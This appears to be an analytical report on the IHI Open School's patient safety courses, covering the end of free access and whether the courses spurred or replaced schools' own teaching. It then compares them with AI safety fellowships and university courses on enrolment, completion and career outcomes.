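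When free access ended, some residency programs had to decide whether to keep requiring the Basic Certificate. CMH's *Quality Improvement & Patient Safety (QIPS) Curriculum 2024-2025* required new residents at this American health system to earn it before they started work. Most future residents learn in March where they will train and begin in the summer. In 2024 they could earn the certificate free at any time in between. In 2025 they had only until the end of April, and a 2026 entrant without the certificate would have needed a subscription if CMH kept the requirement.

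The emergency medicine residency at NMCSD, a naval hospital in San Diego, requires residents to complete IHI modules before joining safety projects and to renew them every three years, according to NMCSD's *Quality Assurance*. Under IHI's current terms, someone has to pay each time. It isn't known whether either program subscribed or changed its rules.

Some evidence suggests that organisations do pay. In its advertising for the school plan, IHI quotes Melvin Blanchard of Greater Baltimore Medical Center, who called the courses "transformative" for the hospital's residency program and said that half of its second-year residents now lead improvement projects. IHI chose the quotation to sell subscriptions, and Blanchard doesn't say when the hospital began using the courses or whether residents had previously used them free.

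A professional association for nurses in British Columbia, Canada, now covers nurse practitioners' access to the 13 courses, and they can claim reimbursement for the hours they spend on them (NNPBC's *IHI Open School* describes the scheme). The association also hosts the access guide that IHI (2025) wrote for subscribers. The scheme is for working professionals, so it provides little evidence of what happened to students who lost their free accounts.

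Chapters were affected too, because they could no longer send every new member to the same free courses. A chapter with ten interested students could now get access for $250, but its school would have to buy it.

Schools that don't want to pay can use other material. Murphy's *What medical students should understand about quality improvement* describes a free online module from the American Medical Association (AMA). The module covers types of measures, sources of data and several improvement methods, including Plan-Do-Study-Act cycles, and is one of 13 in a series that the AMA updated in 2024. But it carries only half an hour of credit, while the Open School's five quality improvement courses take nearly seven hours.

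Short modules were already in use before IHI began charging. LSU GME's *AMA-GCEP Onboarding Curriculum* assigned new residents in Louisiana 23 minutes on quality improvement and 25 minutes on patient safety, from another AMA series. Those 48 minutes may be enough for a school that only needs to show it covers the subjects, but they would be much less help to a student who wants to run a project.

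### Was it right to charge?

Keeping the courses accurate and the website working takes money, and it is reasonable to ask schools for it. A year's access costs $25, less than many textbooks. Schools that pay also get slides, assignments, exams and a way to see who has finished, which could help a teacher build a class around the courses. The programs with the best results combined online lessons with teaching and practice, so a school that uses these materials well might give its students more than a free account did.

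The Open School was meant for students whose schools neglected quality and safety, but most of them now need someone at their school to decide that they are worth paying for. The schools that teach these subjects least are probably among the least likely to subscribe, so their students have lost the most from the change.

Keeping those students out also saves IHI little money. Writing and updating a course costs about the same whether 1,000 or 100,000 people take it, though each extra learner adds some computing and support costs. Charging makes financial sense mainly because some schools are willing to pay. Whether that income is worth the loss of access depends on how many schools subscribe and how many students drop out of the program, and IHI has published neither figure.

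IHI could have charged schools and still sold individual students the same 13 courses for $25 instead of $399. It already required free users to confirm that they were enrolled, and sometimes asked for proof, so it could have checked who qualified in the same way. Some schools might then have told students to buy their own access, but $25 would have been a much smaller barrier than $399. IHI could also have kept accounts free for students in low-income countries, with little risk of losing subscriptions from schools that could afford them.

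## Did it push schools to teach safety, or stand in for their teaching?

The Open School did some of both, and nobody has measured which effect was larger. At a few universities, its students helped to start electives or win academic credit for the subject. Many other schools and residency programs assigned the online courses, with or without adding their own teaching. Little evidence suggests that schools taught less as a result, but few people have looked. National surveys can't isolate the Open School's effect because other pressures on schools were growing at the same time.

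### Four possible effects

The Open School could have pushed schools to develop more safety teaching of their own, for instance because students came back from chapter meetings asking for it. It could also have replaced some of that teaching, if schools relied on the outside courses and developed less than they otherwise would have. Schools could have absorbed the courses, requiring them or giving credit for them while adding little themselves. Or the program could have made no difference, because other forces determined what schools taught.

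| Effect | The school's own teaching, compared with what it would otherwise have been | The Open School courses |
|---|---|---|
| Push | More | Students take them voluntarily or for credit |
| Substitution | Less | The school relies on them |
| Absorption | About the same | The school requires them or gives credit for them |
| No effect | About the same | Only volunteers take them |

Absorption and substitution are hard to tell apart. Suppose two schools each require the 13 certificate courses and teach nothing else on the subject. Without the Open School, one would have taught nothing, so its students gain almost 18 hours of lessons. The other would have hired a teacher and run a 20-hour course with projects at the local hospital, so its students probably lose out. Their timetables look the same, so nobody can tell which school has substituted without knowing what each would have done otherwise.

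### Students who campaigned

IHI wanted students to help change the curriculum. When the IHI Open School published the results of its curriculum search in June 2009, it urged students and faculty to keep working to get quality and safety into every health-profession program. Its later guide for teachers advised recruiting students who had taken a course or two, because they could persuade reluctant faculty that the subject was worth the time.

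The clearest example of a push was at Loyola University of Chicago, where Saranya Kurapati, the student who checked on diabetic foot exams, also created an elective on quality improvement for fourth-year students. Kurapati drew heavily on IHI's material, and Chad Whelan, who directed the university's program for hospitalists (doctors who treat only hospital inpatients), agreed to teach the course. Kurapati told Relias Media there was hope that Loyola would make it part of the curriculum, but it isn't clear whether Loyola did.

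At the University of British Columbia in Canada, chapter leaders won elective credit for the Basic Certificate, according to Madigosky and colleagues. With their faculty advisers, they designed a practicum that connected students with local improvement projects. IHI UBC's flyer for the practicum, *The Quality Improvement Practicum Program* (2014), names the Vancouver Coastal Health Authority as the chapter's partner. However, UBC's *Vancouver Coastal Health Authority Not for Credit Opportunity* (2014) told business students that the practicum could not count towards an MBA.

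Students in British Columbia pushed their university, and it responded by giving elective credit for an outside course. The credit helps students, who no longer have to choose between the certificate and a class that counts toward their degree, but the university didn't have to provide a teacher or any class time.

Duke's chapter did more, helping faculty build a program that matches students from several professions with doctors and health system leaders for improvement work. By early 2017 the program was entering its third year. But having a chapter and good teaching at the same school doesn't prove that one caused the other. Duke's medical school already had a week-long safety course and a required improvement project in the spring of 2009, only a few months after the chapter began, so the chapter can hardly have caused either. More likely, people at Duke already cared about safety, which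 helped both the courses and the chapter get started.

The British Columbia and Duke examples come from IHI's guide, which doesn't show how often chapters tried and failed. The campaigns mostly produced electives and other optional programs, which don't reach uninterested students.

The 2012 survey of clerkship directors by Jain and colleagues suggests why students had limited influence. In it, 38 percent of directors named the lack of a mandate from the dean's office as an obstacle to teaching safety. Students can lobby a dean, but twice as many directors named a lack of faculty time, which students can do little about. David Nash suggested to American Medical News that schools could cut ten lectures on the heart muscle cell to six and use the time for quality and safety. This is sensible advice, but faculty who would lose lectures are unlikely to welcome it.

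The online courses helped more directly with the shortage of trained teachers. A school with nobody to teach run charts could assign QI 104.

### Schools that assigned the courses

By 2017, more than 1,000 universities and hospitals had used the courses in some way. Madigosky and colleagues write that many programs required them for class credit, graduation or certification and many others made them optional, but they don't give a number for either group. The overall total is of little use for measuring how far schools absorbed the courses into their curricula, since it could include a hospital that trained a handful of nurses.

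Their guide does describe two ways to add the courses to a curriculum. In classroom integration, a single teacher adds a course or one lesson to an existing class, or builds a new class around the courses. In program integration, a whole school or residency expects its learners to take the courses. The program can assign them on their own or combine them with other teaching, spread over one year (horizontal integration) or several (vertical integration).

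The courses come closest to replacing a school's own teaching when the school assigns them on their own. Learners complete the Basic Certificate outside their clinical duties and hand in their certificates as proof. Madigosky and colleagues acknowledge that learners get less depth this way, but recommend it as a starting point for academic programs that "aren't yet able to invest significant time or resources." This is reasonable for a school with no qualified teachers, but it also gives a school that doesn't want to invest a respectable way to avoid doing so. Madigosky and colleagues don't report in the guide how many schools that started this way went further.

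Schools have used the Open School in many ways. The medical school WMed bases a half-credit, pass/fail elective for first- and second-year students on Open School material (WMed's *MEDU 7524 Quality Improvement Framework (virtual)*). UC Davis has assigned about ten hours of the courses alongside case studies. The University of South Carolina's medical school made the informal side of the program a requirement, with students having to attend at least one chapter meeting.

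The courses are a small part of what East Tennessee State University teaches medical students about quality and safety. First-year students take a module on the Triple Aim, and second-year students take the safety lessons to prepare for a case discussion. These are two of more than 30 entries in Olive's list of the school's quality and safety content. The rest is the school's own teaching, although some of it has little to do with safety. The school also planned to add patient safety and quality to its joint teaching with other professions in 2019–20. Assigning the modules evidently didn't stop the school from doing more, though we can't tell from the list whether it would have done so sooner without them.

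A school can also decide to teach the subject before it decides to use the Open School. *Interprofessional Team Performance in Pediatric Settings* (Napolitano, Buzalko and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nebraska's medical school set out to add health systems science to its clerkships and assigned IHI's courses as a result. Third-year students took six quality improvement courses and a separate training in teamwork at the start of their pediatric clerkship, then had to rate a real hospital team and write about how it worked. The push for this came from inside the college, and IHI's courses made it easier to arrange.

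### What Colorado and Stirling added

Whether absorbing the courses is good for students depends largely on what the school adds. At the University of Colorado's medical school, students take PS 105, on responding to adverse events, and then attend a discussion with a panel of patients, health professionals and hospital representatives who have been involved in such events. Afterwards they talk in small groups and role-play telling a patient about an error. For PS 104, on teamwork, they take the online course, go to a lecture and then shadow teams in local hospitals.

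The University of Stirling built both the Basic Certificate and the Practicum into its nursing curriculum, so its students had to do a project after the lessons. Vanderbilt's compulsory course also combined the online courses with projects.

One way to judge how deeply a school has integrated the courses is to ask what would remain of its safety teaching without them. A program that only collects certificates would have nothing left. Colorado would still have its panel, role play and hospital visits, and would need only some new reading to prepare students for them. Stirling would have to replace more, but it would still have staff who know how to supervise hundreds of projects.

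Both examples come from IHI's guide, whose first author, Wendy Madigosky, leads Colorado's teaching. The accounts of what students do are probably accurate, but neither school reports what it would have taught without the Open School. Madigosky already ran a large part of Colorado's curriculum and was interested in safety, so students there might have had the panel discussion anyway.

Absorbing the courses can also help a school build its own teaching later. East Carolina University made the Basic Certificate a requirement of a year-long fellowship for its faculty, who must also complete an improvement project. The courses therefore helped train teachers in a subject that many schools had left out because they had nobody to teach it. If those teachers later designed new classes, the Open School did eventually push the university to teach safety itself, even though the university began by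 assigning outside courses.

### Did any school teach less?

Almost all the direct testimony that the Open School stood in for schools' own teaching comes from Vineet Arora's remark in 2009 that the program eased the pressure on faculty at the University of Chicago. The remark is weak evidence in context, because Arora had just described the Open School as an addition to the medical school's formal coursework, and also told O'Reilly that it could encourage schools to offer more. Arora didn't say that Chicago had dropped or postponed anything.

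Later events at Chicago fit the more hopeful half of the remark better. By August 2010, the quality and safety track that the chapter had helped design included the Open School courses. First-year students could take a ten-week elective in which they learned improvement tools and set up a project. One class in a separate graduate program in health administration required two of the online courses. IHI Open School's *What's the University of Chicago* (2010) describes an orientation session at which the whole first-year class, about 88 students, heard about the track.

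The program seems to have pushed Chicago to offer more, and Chicago also incorporated the courses. But the track was optional, and the chapter's co-founder, Caitlin Schaninger, had wanted the teaching to reach every student. It's unclear whether the faculty would have created a compulsory course sooner without the Open School to ease the need for one.

It is more plausible that the courses replaced teaching in residency programs than in medical schools. In 2008 a medical school could leave safety out almost entirely, so without the online courses many schools would probably have taught none. Residency programs had to teach safety to satisfy the ACGME, and without the courses they would have needed another way to do so. The requirement was loose enough that a program could meet it with course certificates. IHI's guide advises teachers to show administrators how the courses can help satisfy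 accreditors.

Without online courses, some programs might have built good teaching of their own. In 2017 the University of Colorado started an academy that brings together fellows (doctors training in a subspecialty after residency) from 44 disciplines for three seminars, so that a few qualified teachers can reach all of them. Other universities with the same shortage of teachers have less reason to do this if an online course will do. In other programs, though, the likely alternative was weaker teaching. Neumeier, Levy and colleagues write in *Expanding Training in Quality Improvement and Patient Safety* (2020) that fellows' training in the subject is often insufficient despite the ACGME's requirement, because programs lack faculty time and expertise.

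Port and Donnelly report that the residency at Inova Children's Hospital, which replaced its core lectures with the courses, now holds seven to ten workshops of 50 minutes each and has every resident analyse the causes of a real safety event. Counting only lectures could therefore make the courses look like a substitute for the residency's own teaching.

In 2025, IHI prepared an answer for students whose schools still required the courses, which is further evidence that some schools had come to depend on them. These schools may have built the courses into their own teaching or used them in place of it, and IHI didn't indicate how many schools still required them. IHI says it designed the courses to complement classroom learning and clinical experience (IHI's *Open School for Higher Learning & Residency Programs*), but it can't make a school provide the classroom teaching.

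### Why the dates don't settle it

Schools had several other reasons to teach safety. Residency programs answered to the ACGME, and both CMH and the Qatar residency described in *Science of quality improvement* cite its expectations to explain their teaching. Medical schools later faced similar pressure, and *Changing medical student attitudes to patient safety* reports that they must now provide basic safety instruction to meet accreditation requirements. Exams may also have mattered, because students study what examiners ask. Kane and colleagues mention a recommendation to put safety questions in specialist certification exams, though it isn't clear how much the licensing exams for medical students changed. The AAMC lists identifying system failures and contributing to a culture of safety as one of its core activities for new residents, as *Integrating patient safety education into early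 medical education* explains, and in 2019 it published a full set of competencies in quality and safety.

Several of these causes can influence the same class. In 2019 Harvard Medical School introduced two one-hour sessions for students on clerkships, with a month of independent work in between. According to the AAMC, Harvard designed them around the AAMC's expectation about system failures, but the students also use an IHI worksheet to analyse a safety event. It is unclear from this whether Harvard would have introduced the sessions if either the AAMC's expectation or IHI's materials had not existed.

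The national trend began too early for the Open School to have started it. Kane and colleagues found no patient safety content in their database for students graduating before 2004. The number of schools listing some then rose every year up to the classes of 2007 and 2008. Part of that increase may only reflect schools starting to use the term in their course descriptions, but an increase is consistent with the clerkship directors' surveys.

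If the share of schools with a safety curriculum rose steadily between those surveys, from 25 percent in 2006 to 45.6 percent in 2012, it gained about 3.4 percentage points a year:

(45.6 − 25) ÷ 6 ≈ 3.4

About 7 of the 20.6 points would then have come in the two years before the launch. The Open School may have contributed to the remaining 14 points, or the earlier trend may have continued without it. Two surveys are too few to show whether the rise sped up after 2008.

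The AAMC's 2019 competencies can't have caused a rise that had already happened by 2012. But *To Err Is Human*, the ACGME's requirements and the Open School all came early enough to have contributed to it, and the first two affected schools whether or not they had a chapter.

### Comparing schools with early and late chapters

A better study would compare schools that had different amounts of contact with the Open School during the same years. Accreditors and national reports affect all of them, so comparing how much each group changed would largely remove those influences.

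Chapters tend to start where people already care about safety, so a simple comparison of schools with and without them would be unfair. The University of North Texas Health Science Center, for example, has both a revived chapter and one of the most demanding safety courses in the country. Its medical school requires third-year students to study safety for two weeks and prepare for a professional certification exam. In *Incorporating the Certified Professional in Patient Safety credential into undergraduate medical curriculum*, Gelinas, Hassan and colleagues (2025) followed 430 of these students and found that their knowledge improved in all five areas tested. The university's patient safety department may be the reason it has both the course and the chapter.

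It would be fairer to study only schools that started a chapter at some point, and to compare those that did so by the end of 2009 with those that waited until after 2012. All of them eventually had someone interested enough to begin. Researchers would collect old timetables and syllabuses and count the hours of required safety teaching by each school's own staff. They would count hours of assigned Open School courses separately. Here are some made-up averages for the school's own teaching:

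| Schools | Hours in 2007 | Hours in 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter by the end of 2009 | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Chapter after 2012 | 3 | 6 | +3 |

The late starters show roughly what would have happened without a chapter, so the estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(9 − 4) − (6 − 3) = 2 hours

A positive result like this would suggest that the chapters pushed schools to teach safety, and a negative one that they stood in for the schools' teaching. A result near zero would look like absorption if the early group had assigned many more hours of Open School courses. If the groups didn't differ on either measure, the chapters probably made little difference. Researchers should also check that the two groups had been changing at the same rate before 2008. If the early group was already pulling ahead, its later lead would be much weaker evidence that the chapters had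 an effect.

Even a careful study might not give a clear answer, because there are so few medical schools. Suppose it included 60 in each group, and the change in hours had a standard deviation (a measure of how much schools differ) of 8 hours. The margin of error at the usual 95 percent level would be:

1.96 × 8 × √(1/60 + 1/60) ≈ 2.9 hours

An estimated gain of 2 hours would then be compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 1 hour to a gain of about 5. Researchers could narrow the range by adding nursing and pharmacy schools, which the Open School also served.

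Counting the hours would be difficult as well. Olive's first list for East Tennessee left out the second-year case discussion and the Open School lessons that went with it, which were added only in an update. An outsider working from a ten-year-old syllabus will miss more than someone inside the school. The LCME's questionnaire would be easier to use, but its tick boxes are too crude for counting hours.

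This design would also measure only the effect of chapters. Students everywhere could take the free courses from 2008, so there are no schools without access to compare.

### Before and after May 2025

Now that free accounts have ended, researchers could compare how teaching changes at schools that relied on them and at schools that already paid for a subscription. If the free courses had been replacing teaching that schools could provide, some of the schools that lost them should start to build their own. If schools had merely absorbed the courses, they would tend to pay for them or drop the requirement without replacing it. A school like Colorado, with plenty of teaching around the courses, should change little.

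Many schools may have paid, because IHI set the new price at only $25 per student. Their teaching would then stay the same, and researchers would learn little about what these schools would have done without the courses. Others may have switched to free modules from the American Medical Association. The schools that did neither would be the most informative, but they probably also had the least money or interest, so their response may not be typical.

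Taking the courses away also wouldn't undo all of their earlier effects. If a chapter persuaded a school to create an elective in 2010, the school won't necessarily cancel it because its students lost their free accounts 15 years later. This comparison is therefore better for finding out whether the Open School stood in for schools' own teaching than whether it once pushed them to teach safety.

IHI's registration records could probably identify the schools whose students used free accounts most. The baseline should be the 2023–24 academic year, because IHI began warning schools in autumn 2024 and some may have changed their plans before the accounts closed. Researchers would need to request that year's syllabuses soon, before schools overwrite them.

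## How does it compare with extracurricular AI safety fellowships?

AI safety fellowships also teach a subject outside students' degree programs, but they are smaller than the Open School, and most select their participants. The Open School was meant for every future clinician, while most fellowships look for people who might pursue careers in AI safety. Several universities now offer AI safety courses for credit, though there is little evidence that fellowships led to them.

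AI safety fellowships vary widely in commitment. Some are weekly reading groups where students discuss AI risk over a free dinner, while others pay researchers a stipend to work full time for three months. This comparison also includes open online courses because they cover much of the same introductory material as the reading groups.

### Open online courses

The closest counterpart to the Open School's courses comes from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge. Newcomers usually start with its 25-hour course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to BlueDot's *AGI Strategy*, the course takes five days or five weeks. Each day or week, participants read and write for three hours, then join about eight others for a two-hour video discussion with a facilitator. The course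 is free and leads to a certificate. Applicants don't need a particular background, but BlueDot wants people who intend to act on what they learn.

BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and another 3,500 in 2024. By 2026 the page gave a total of 12,000 people trained. It doesn't define "trained", so the total may include people who dropped out.

The most recent detailed completion figures are from a 2024 alignment course that BlueDot no longer lists. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 67 percent of participants attended the eighth session and 50 percent submitted a project. In the February 2023 course, only 17 percent submitted one. Jones thought templates, weekly goals and keeping people in the same group might explain some of the recent improvement. Judges rated 56 percent of the 2024 projects as high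 quality, so 28 percent of all participants submitted one rated that highly. Participants remembered the content well, but Jones rated the course only "okay" at developing their motivation and skills.

AI Safety Collab, a smaller program of discussion groups, began in Germany and takes two to three hours a week. AIS Collab Germany reports that 118 people applied in winter 2023, 63 attended at least one session and 30 finished. Of the 83 people who applied in summer 2024, 60 attended and 38 finished. In spring 2025, after spreading to other countries, the program received 372 applications and assigned 236 people to groups.

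Philanthropy pays for most of this teaching. BlueDot has raised $71 million, including a two-year grant of about $5 million described in Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support* (2024). Without adjusting for inflation, that grant was more than 30 times what the MacArthur Foundation gave IHI for the Open School's launch. BlueDot also spends money on finding participants. In a 2024 advertising test, LinkedIn ads cost it about £228 per accepted applicant.

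### Reading groups run by students

University groups resemble the Open School's chapters, except that their main activity is usually a fixed course of meetings. The AI Safety Student Team at Harvard (AISST) runs an eight-week technical group that meets for two hours a week, with a meal. The group has had over 100 applicants a semester and accepted about half (AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*). AISST's policy group has had similar numbers and sets no work between meetings (AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*). MAIA, the student group at MIT, runs an eight-week course that also has no homework (MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, 2026). At Yale, a six-week course on AI policy admitted more than 40 students in one semester (Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms*).

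*Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* gives the fullest figures. The initiative's groups last six weeks, and some of their members are not students.

| Georgia Tech reading groups | Applications | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, fall 2025 | 150 | about 58 |
| Policy, fall 2025 | 94 | about 22 |
| Technical, spring 2026 | 88 | 68 |
| Policy, spring 2026 | 27 | 21 |

The initiative accepted a third of applicants in the fall and three-quarters in the spring. It said it had turned away several great applicants in the fall because it lacked room. By the end, the policy groups had kept 85 percent of their starting size and the technical groups 50 percent. Many members stopped doing the readings, so the organisers are thinking of moving the reading into the meetings.

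*Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* reports the organisers' estimate that fewer than 20 percent of their fellows became engaged members in the previous academic year. About 40 people later joined study groups, where they worked through demanding technical exercises and got help only when they asked for it. Two of them still work with the initiative, which has closed the groups.

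Open Philanthropy used to fund student organisers directly. Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024, announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that it was taking over this role. According to Kairos, its program supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries in fall 2025 and has since grown to more than 100 organisers a semester. The Open School had chapters at 122 schools within about a year of its launch. Neither figure measures active groups, because some AI safety groups operate without Kairos's money and some Open School chapters may have done very little.

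### Mentored research

MATS, which places fellows with experienced AI safety researchers, is far more demanding than a reading group. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a program of 10 to 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, mostly in Berkeley or London, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. That is 400 to 480 hours, more than 20 times the length of the Open School's Basic Certificate. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food.

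MATS received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 1,296 for the previous cohort (MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*). Software screened and scored the applications, about 600 people reached the final stage, and MATS made about 120 offers:

120 ÷ 2,210 ≈ 5.4 percent

Some of the rejected applicants might have done just as well. MATS (2026), an internal-style analysis of five cohorts, found that applications explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows, depending on the cohort. One coding test helped predict who got in but didn't predict mentors' ratings.

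SPAR, which Kairos also runs, is remote and part-time. It had 309 participants in fall 2025. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 three-month projects, most requiring 5 to 20 hours a week, and SPAR told applicants they didn't need research experience. A later 2026 round received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and SPAR expected to accept well over 500 people, or about one applicant in twelve.

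Neither program appears to publish a completion rate. MATS reports that roughly 80 percent of recent fellows who applied for a 6-to-12-month extension were accepted, but that figure excludes fellows who dropped out or never applied.

### Comparing the same counts

The Open School's million registrations can't fairly be compared with MATS's 120 fellows, because registering took a few minutes and IHI didn't pick the most promising students, while MATS applicants faced essays, tests and sometimes interviews. The table therefore compares people at similar stages. It counts Open School students as finishing only if they earned the full certificate, because a single 80-minute course is much shorter than any of the fellowships.

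| Program and date | Registered or applied | Started or accepted | Finished | Finished, as a share of those who started (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open School, total to May 2012 | 93,895 | 59,965 | 3,923 | 6.5 |
| AI Safety Collab, winter 2023 | 118 | 63 | 30 | 48 |
| AI Safety Collab, summer 2024 | 83 | 60 | 38 | 63 |
| Georgia Tech reading groups, 2025–26 | 359 | about 169 | about 100 | about 59 |
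| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,210 | about 120 | – | – |
| SPAR, later round in 2026 | 6,000 | over 500 expected | – | – |

The number of Georgia Tech finishers is an estimate, made by applying the 50 and 85 percent figures to everyone accepted. It includes people who were still attending at the end, even if they had skipped the readings.

The fellowships lose far fewer people than the Open School, probably because of their format rather than their subject. Reading groups have a start date, a weekly meeting and other members who notice when someone is absent. Most Open School learners worked alone, and many wanted only one or two courses. The African health professionals who took the certificate as a group in 2024 completed it at a higher rate than members of Georgia Tech's technical reading groups completed theirs.

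BlueDot also looks larger when the two programs are compared at a similar age. About four years after its first AI safety course, BlueDot had trained 12,000 people, mostly through courses of 25 to 30 hours. The Open School had awarded fewer than 4,000 certificates to students and residents. Even if only half of BlueDot's participants finished, more people had completed its courses, which were of at least comparable length. The Open School later grew much larger than BlueDot, and it also reached many more people with shorter lessons.

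### When a small number is a success

IHI wanted to reach every future clinician, so low numbers were a failure by its own standard. MATS can succeed with a cohort of 120 if its members go on to do useful research that nobody else would have done. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* puts the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about 2,000, so a cohort of that size is equal to 6 percent of the field.

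Georgia Tech's organisers have taken this reasoning furthest, advising other groups to spend most of their time on a few highly motivated people rather than trying to reach many. More than 15 of their members obtained paid fellowships or full-time roles in the past academic year. A medical school would be doing a poor job if it taught patient safety only to its most motivated students.

But some AI safety programs need large numbers of people to succeed. BlueDot wants 100,000 people working on the problem by 2030. If MATS trained three cohorts of 120 a year, it would take more than 270 years to supply the 98,000 still needed. BlueDot therefore has to recruit widely, although it still measures success by people's careers rather than by how many understand the subject.

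There is also a case for teaching everyone who builds AI. If the main dangers come from ordinary engineers who release poorly tested systems, a small group of safety specialists won't be enough, just as one patient safety officer can't stop every wrong dose in a hospital. But if preventing disaster depends mostly on solving hard research problems, a few hundred well-chosen people could matter more than a lecture for every computer science student. People in the field disagree about which dangers matter most, so they can reasonably disagree about whether selective fellowships are enough.

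### Do fellows go on to work in AI safety?

Many alumni of AI safety fellowships go on to work in the field, at least from the most selective programs. MATS says that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now do. But it chose them from a large pool, and many were probably heading into the field anyway. MATS also reports that, of 123 alumni who answered a survey in 2025, 32 credited the program with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The last three benefits help a person get a job but don't necessarily make them better at it. The survey was also voluntary and attracted mostly successful alumni.

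Kairos identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programs. An AI agent searched for former participants, and Kairos's staff checked the results. The programs had already supported more than 900 people by fall 2025, so probably fewer than one in ten took such a job. However, the search may have missed some who did, and recent participants have had little time to find one.

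The reading groups have weaker evidence. In UBC AI Safety's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, an organiser in British Columbia describes hoping that many students would change their career plans after hearing strong arguments about AI risk. The group asked participants about their intentions at the first and last sessions, and the answers went against that hope. AI Safety Collab reports that a quarter of its summer 2024 participants would not otherwise have joined any AI safety program, but that is about two of the roughly eight people who answered the survey.

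### Have fellowships led to university courses?

Several American universities offer courses for credit, but faculty and researchers seem to have started them on their own initiative. Harvard has the best-documented example. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist there, used *Call for suggestions* to announce plans for a graduate course and ask the public what it should cover. He wanted to learn from older safety fields, including aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control. The course ran in fall 2025 with 65 students. Only 35 of them rated it, giving it 4.43 out of 5 against a department average of 3.99, according to Harvard (2025). Barak (2026) has posted notes from the course's second run this fall.

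Harvard's student group had been running reading groups since fall 2022, three years before the course began. Barak may have learned from them that students were interested, but the order of events is weak evidence of this, as it was for Duke's Open School chapter. Barak could also have come to the subject through his job on OpenAI's technical staff, which the course page discloses as a potential conflict of interest. Barak writes in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that OpenAI speakers were easier to recruit, though the confirmed guests also included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and independent safety organisations.

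The clearest link between the group and the course is a student who helped organise the group and took the course. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, the student says they wanted to learn about threats they might have overlooked. The group kept recruiting for its own reading groups in spring 2026, so the course hadn't replaced them.

At Stanford, a postdoctoral researcher, Max Lamparth, created CS 120, an introduction to AI safety (Stanford). It was taught in fall 2024, and only people at Stanford could sit in without enrolling, according to Stanford (2024). Other courses have come from professors:

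- Princeton's *COS 598A* is an advanced seminar taught by Peter Henderson, in which students debate research papers.
- UCSD's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) was taught by Yu-Xiang Wang, with free access to a company's model-training service for homework and projects.
- University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, taught by Daniel Brown, requires a research project and a written report.

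There is no public account of student organisers or fellowship alumni helping to start any of these five courses. But course pages rarely record who lobbied for a course, and five examples can't represent every university.

Nobody seems to have surveyed how many computer science departments offer or require AI safety teaching. Medicine had such a survey in 2006, before the Open School began. Researchers could start with course catalogues, but they would have the same problem Kane and colleagues had when they searched for patient safety. Of the five courses above, only Stanford's and Princeton's have the exact phrase "AI safety" in their titles. Researchers would also need to check whether each course is compulsory. Harvard's and Princeton's are advanced electives, so they probably miss uninterested students, as the fellowships do.

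Georgia Tech offers the strongest evidence that a student group can push a university to do more. In 2024–25 the group's organisers found no professors actively interested in AI safety. A year later, after meeting about eight more professors individually, they had verbal agreements from at least six faculty members to contribute to a research centre, and a go-ahead from the dean of computing. These promises concern research, and although a centre might hire people who later teach AI safety, the organisers don't report winning a new course or a place in the required curriculum.

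### Do fellowships draw people away from universities?

Fellowships could also take the students, teachers and money that departments would need to build their own teaching. Kairos reports that more people are making risky moves into AI safety, including leaving university to work on it. An organiser at the University of Chicago, commenting on Georgia Tech's account of 2024–25, knew of three students there who had dropped out. MATS says its autumn 2026 program ran from 28 September to 4 December, and a student could hardly take a normal set of classes alongside 40 hours of research a week.

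Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has committed $50 million to Kairos over two years, money that could have paid for professorships or new courses. SPAR's mentors include people at Harvard, MIT, Oxford and Cambridge, and the hours they spend on its projects might otherwise go to students at their own universities. But no one has shown that the funder would have given this money to departments, or that the mentors teach less because of SPAR. Three students leaving Chicago is also a small number.

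Fellowships can bring assistants and money to university research, but they can also draw researchers away. At Georgia Tech, Glenn Matlin, a computer science doctoral student, recruited many undergraduates from the student group for research projects and called the group "a third lab". According to Georgia Tech, the reading group also helped Matlin apply to MATS, which led to further research funding. But according to the student group's later retrospective, Matlin is now on a MATS extension and starting a new organisation. If that takes Matlin away from Georgia Tech, its undergraduates may lose one of the few people there who could supervise them.

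### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Medical reformers could hope that one change to the LCME's standards would reach every school that grants the M.D. Machine learning has no body that can make every future AI developer study safety first, and people can train or release a model without a licence. Campaigners would have to persuade departments and employers one at a time, and even a compulsory course would miss people who learned to build AI elsewhere.

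The harms to be prevented are also clearer in medicine. Nobody doubts that a tenfold overdose is one of them. Barak's plans for the Harvard course listed malfunction, misuse, arms races, surveillance, bias, misalignment and loss of human control, among other dangers. An excellent course could cover two or three of these and leave out the ones that another teacher considers most urgent. An accreditor would therefore have to define AI safety before requiring it.

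The two fields also differ in what students can measure. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak uses a saying that could have come from the Open School, that you can't improve what you don't measure, but adds that safety is often harder to measure because it may depend on worst-case behaviour and complicated interactions between people and machines. A ward can count wrong doses every week and plot them on a run chart. AI safety students can't do the same for a catastrophe that has never happened, so they have to study substitutes, such as how often a model deceives its users in a test.

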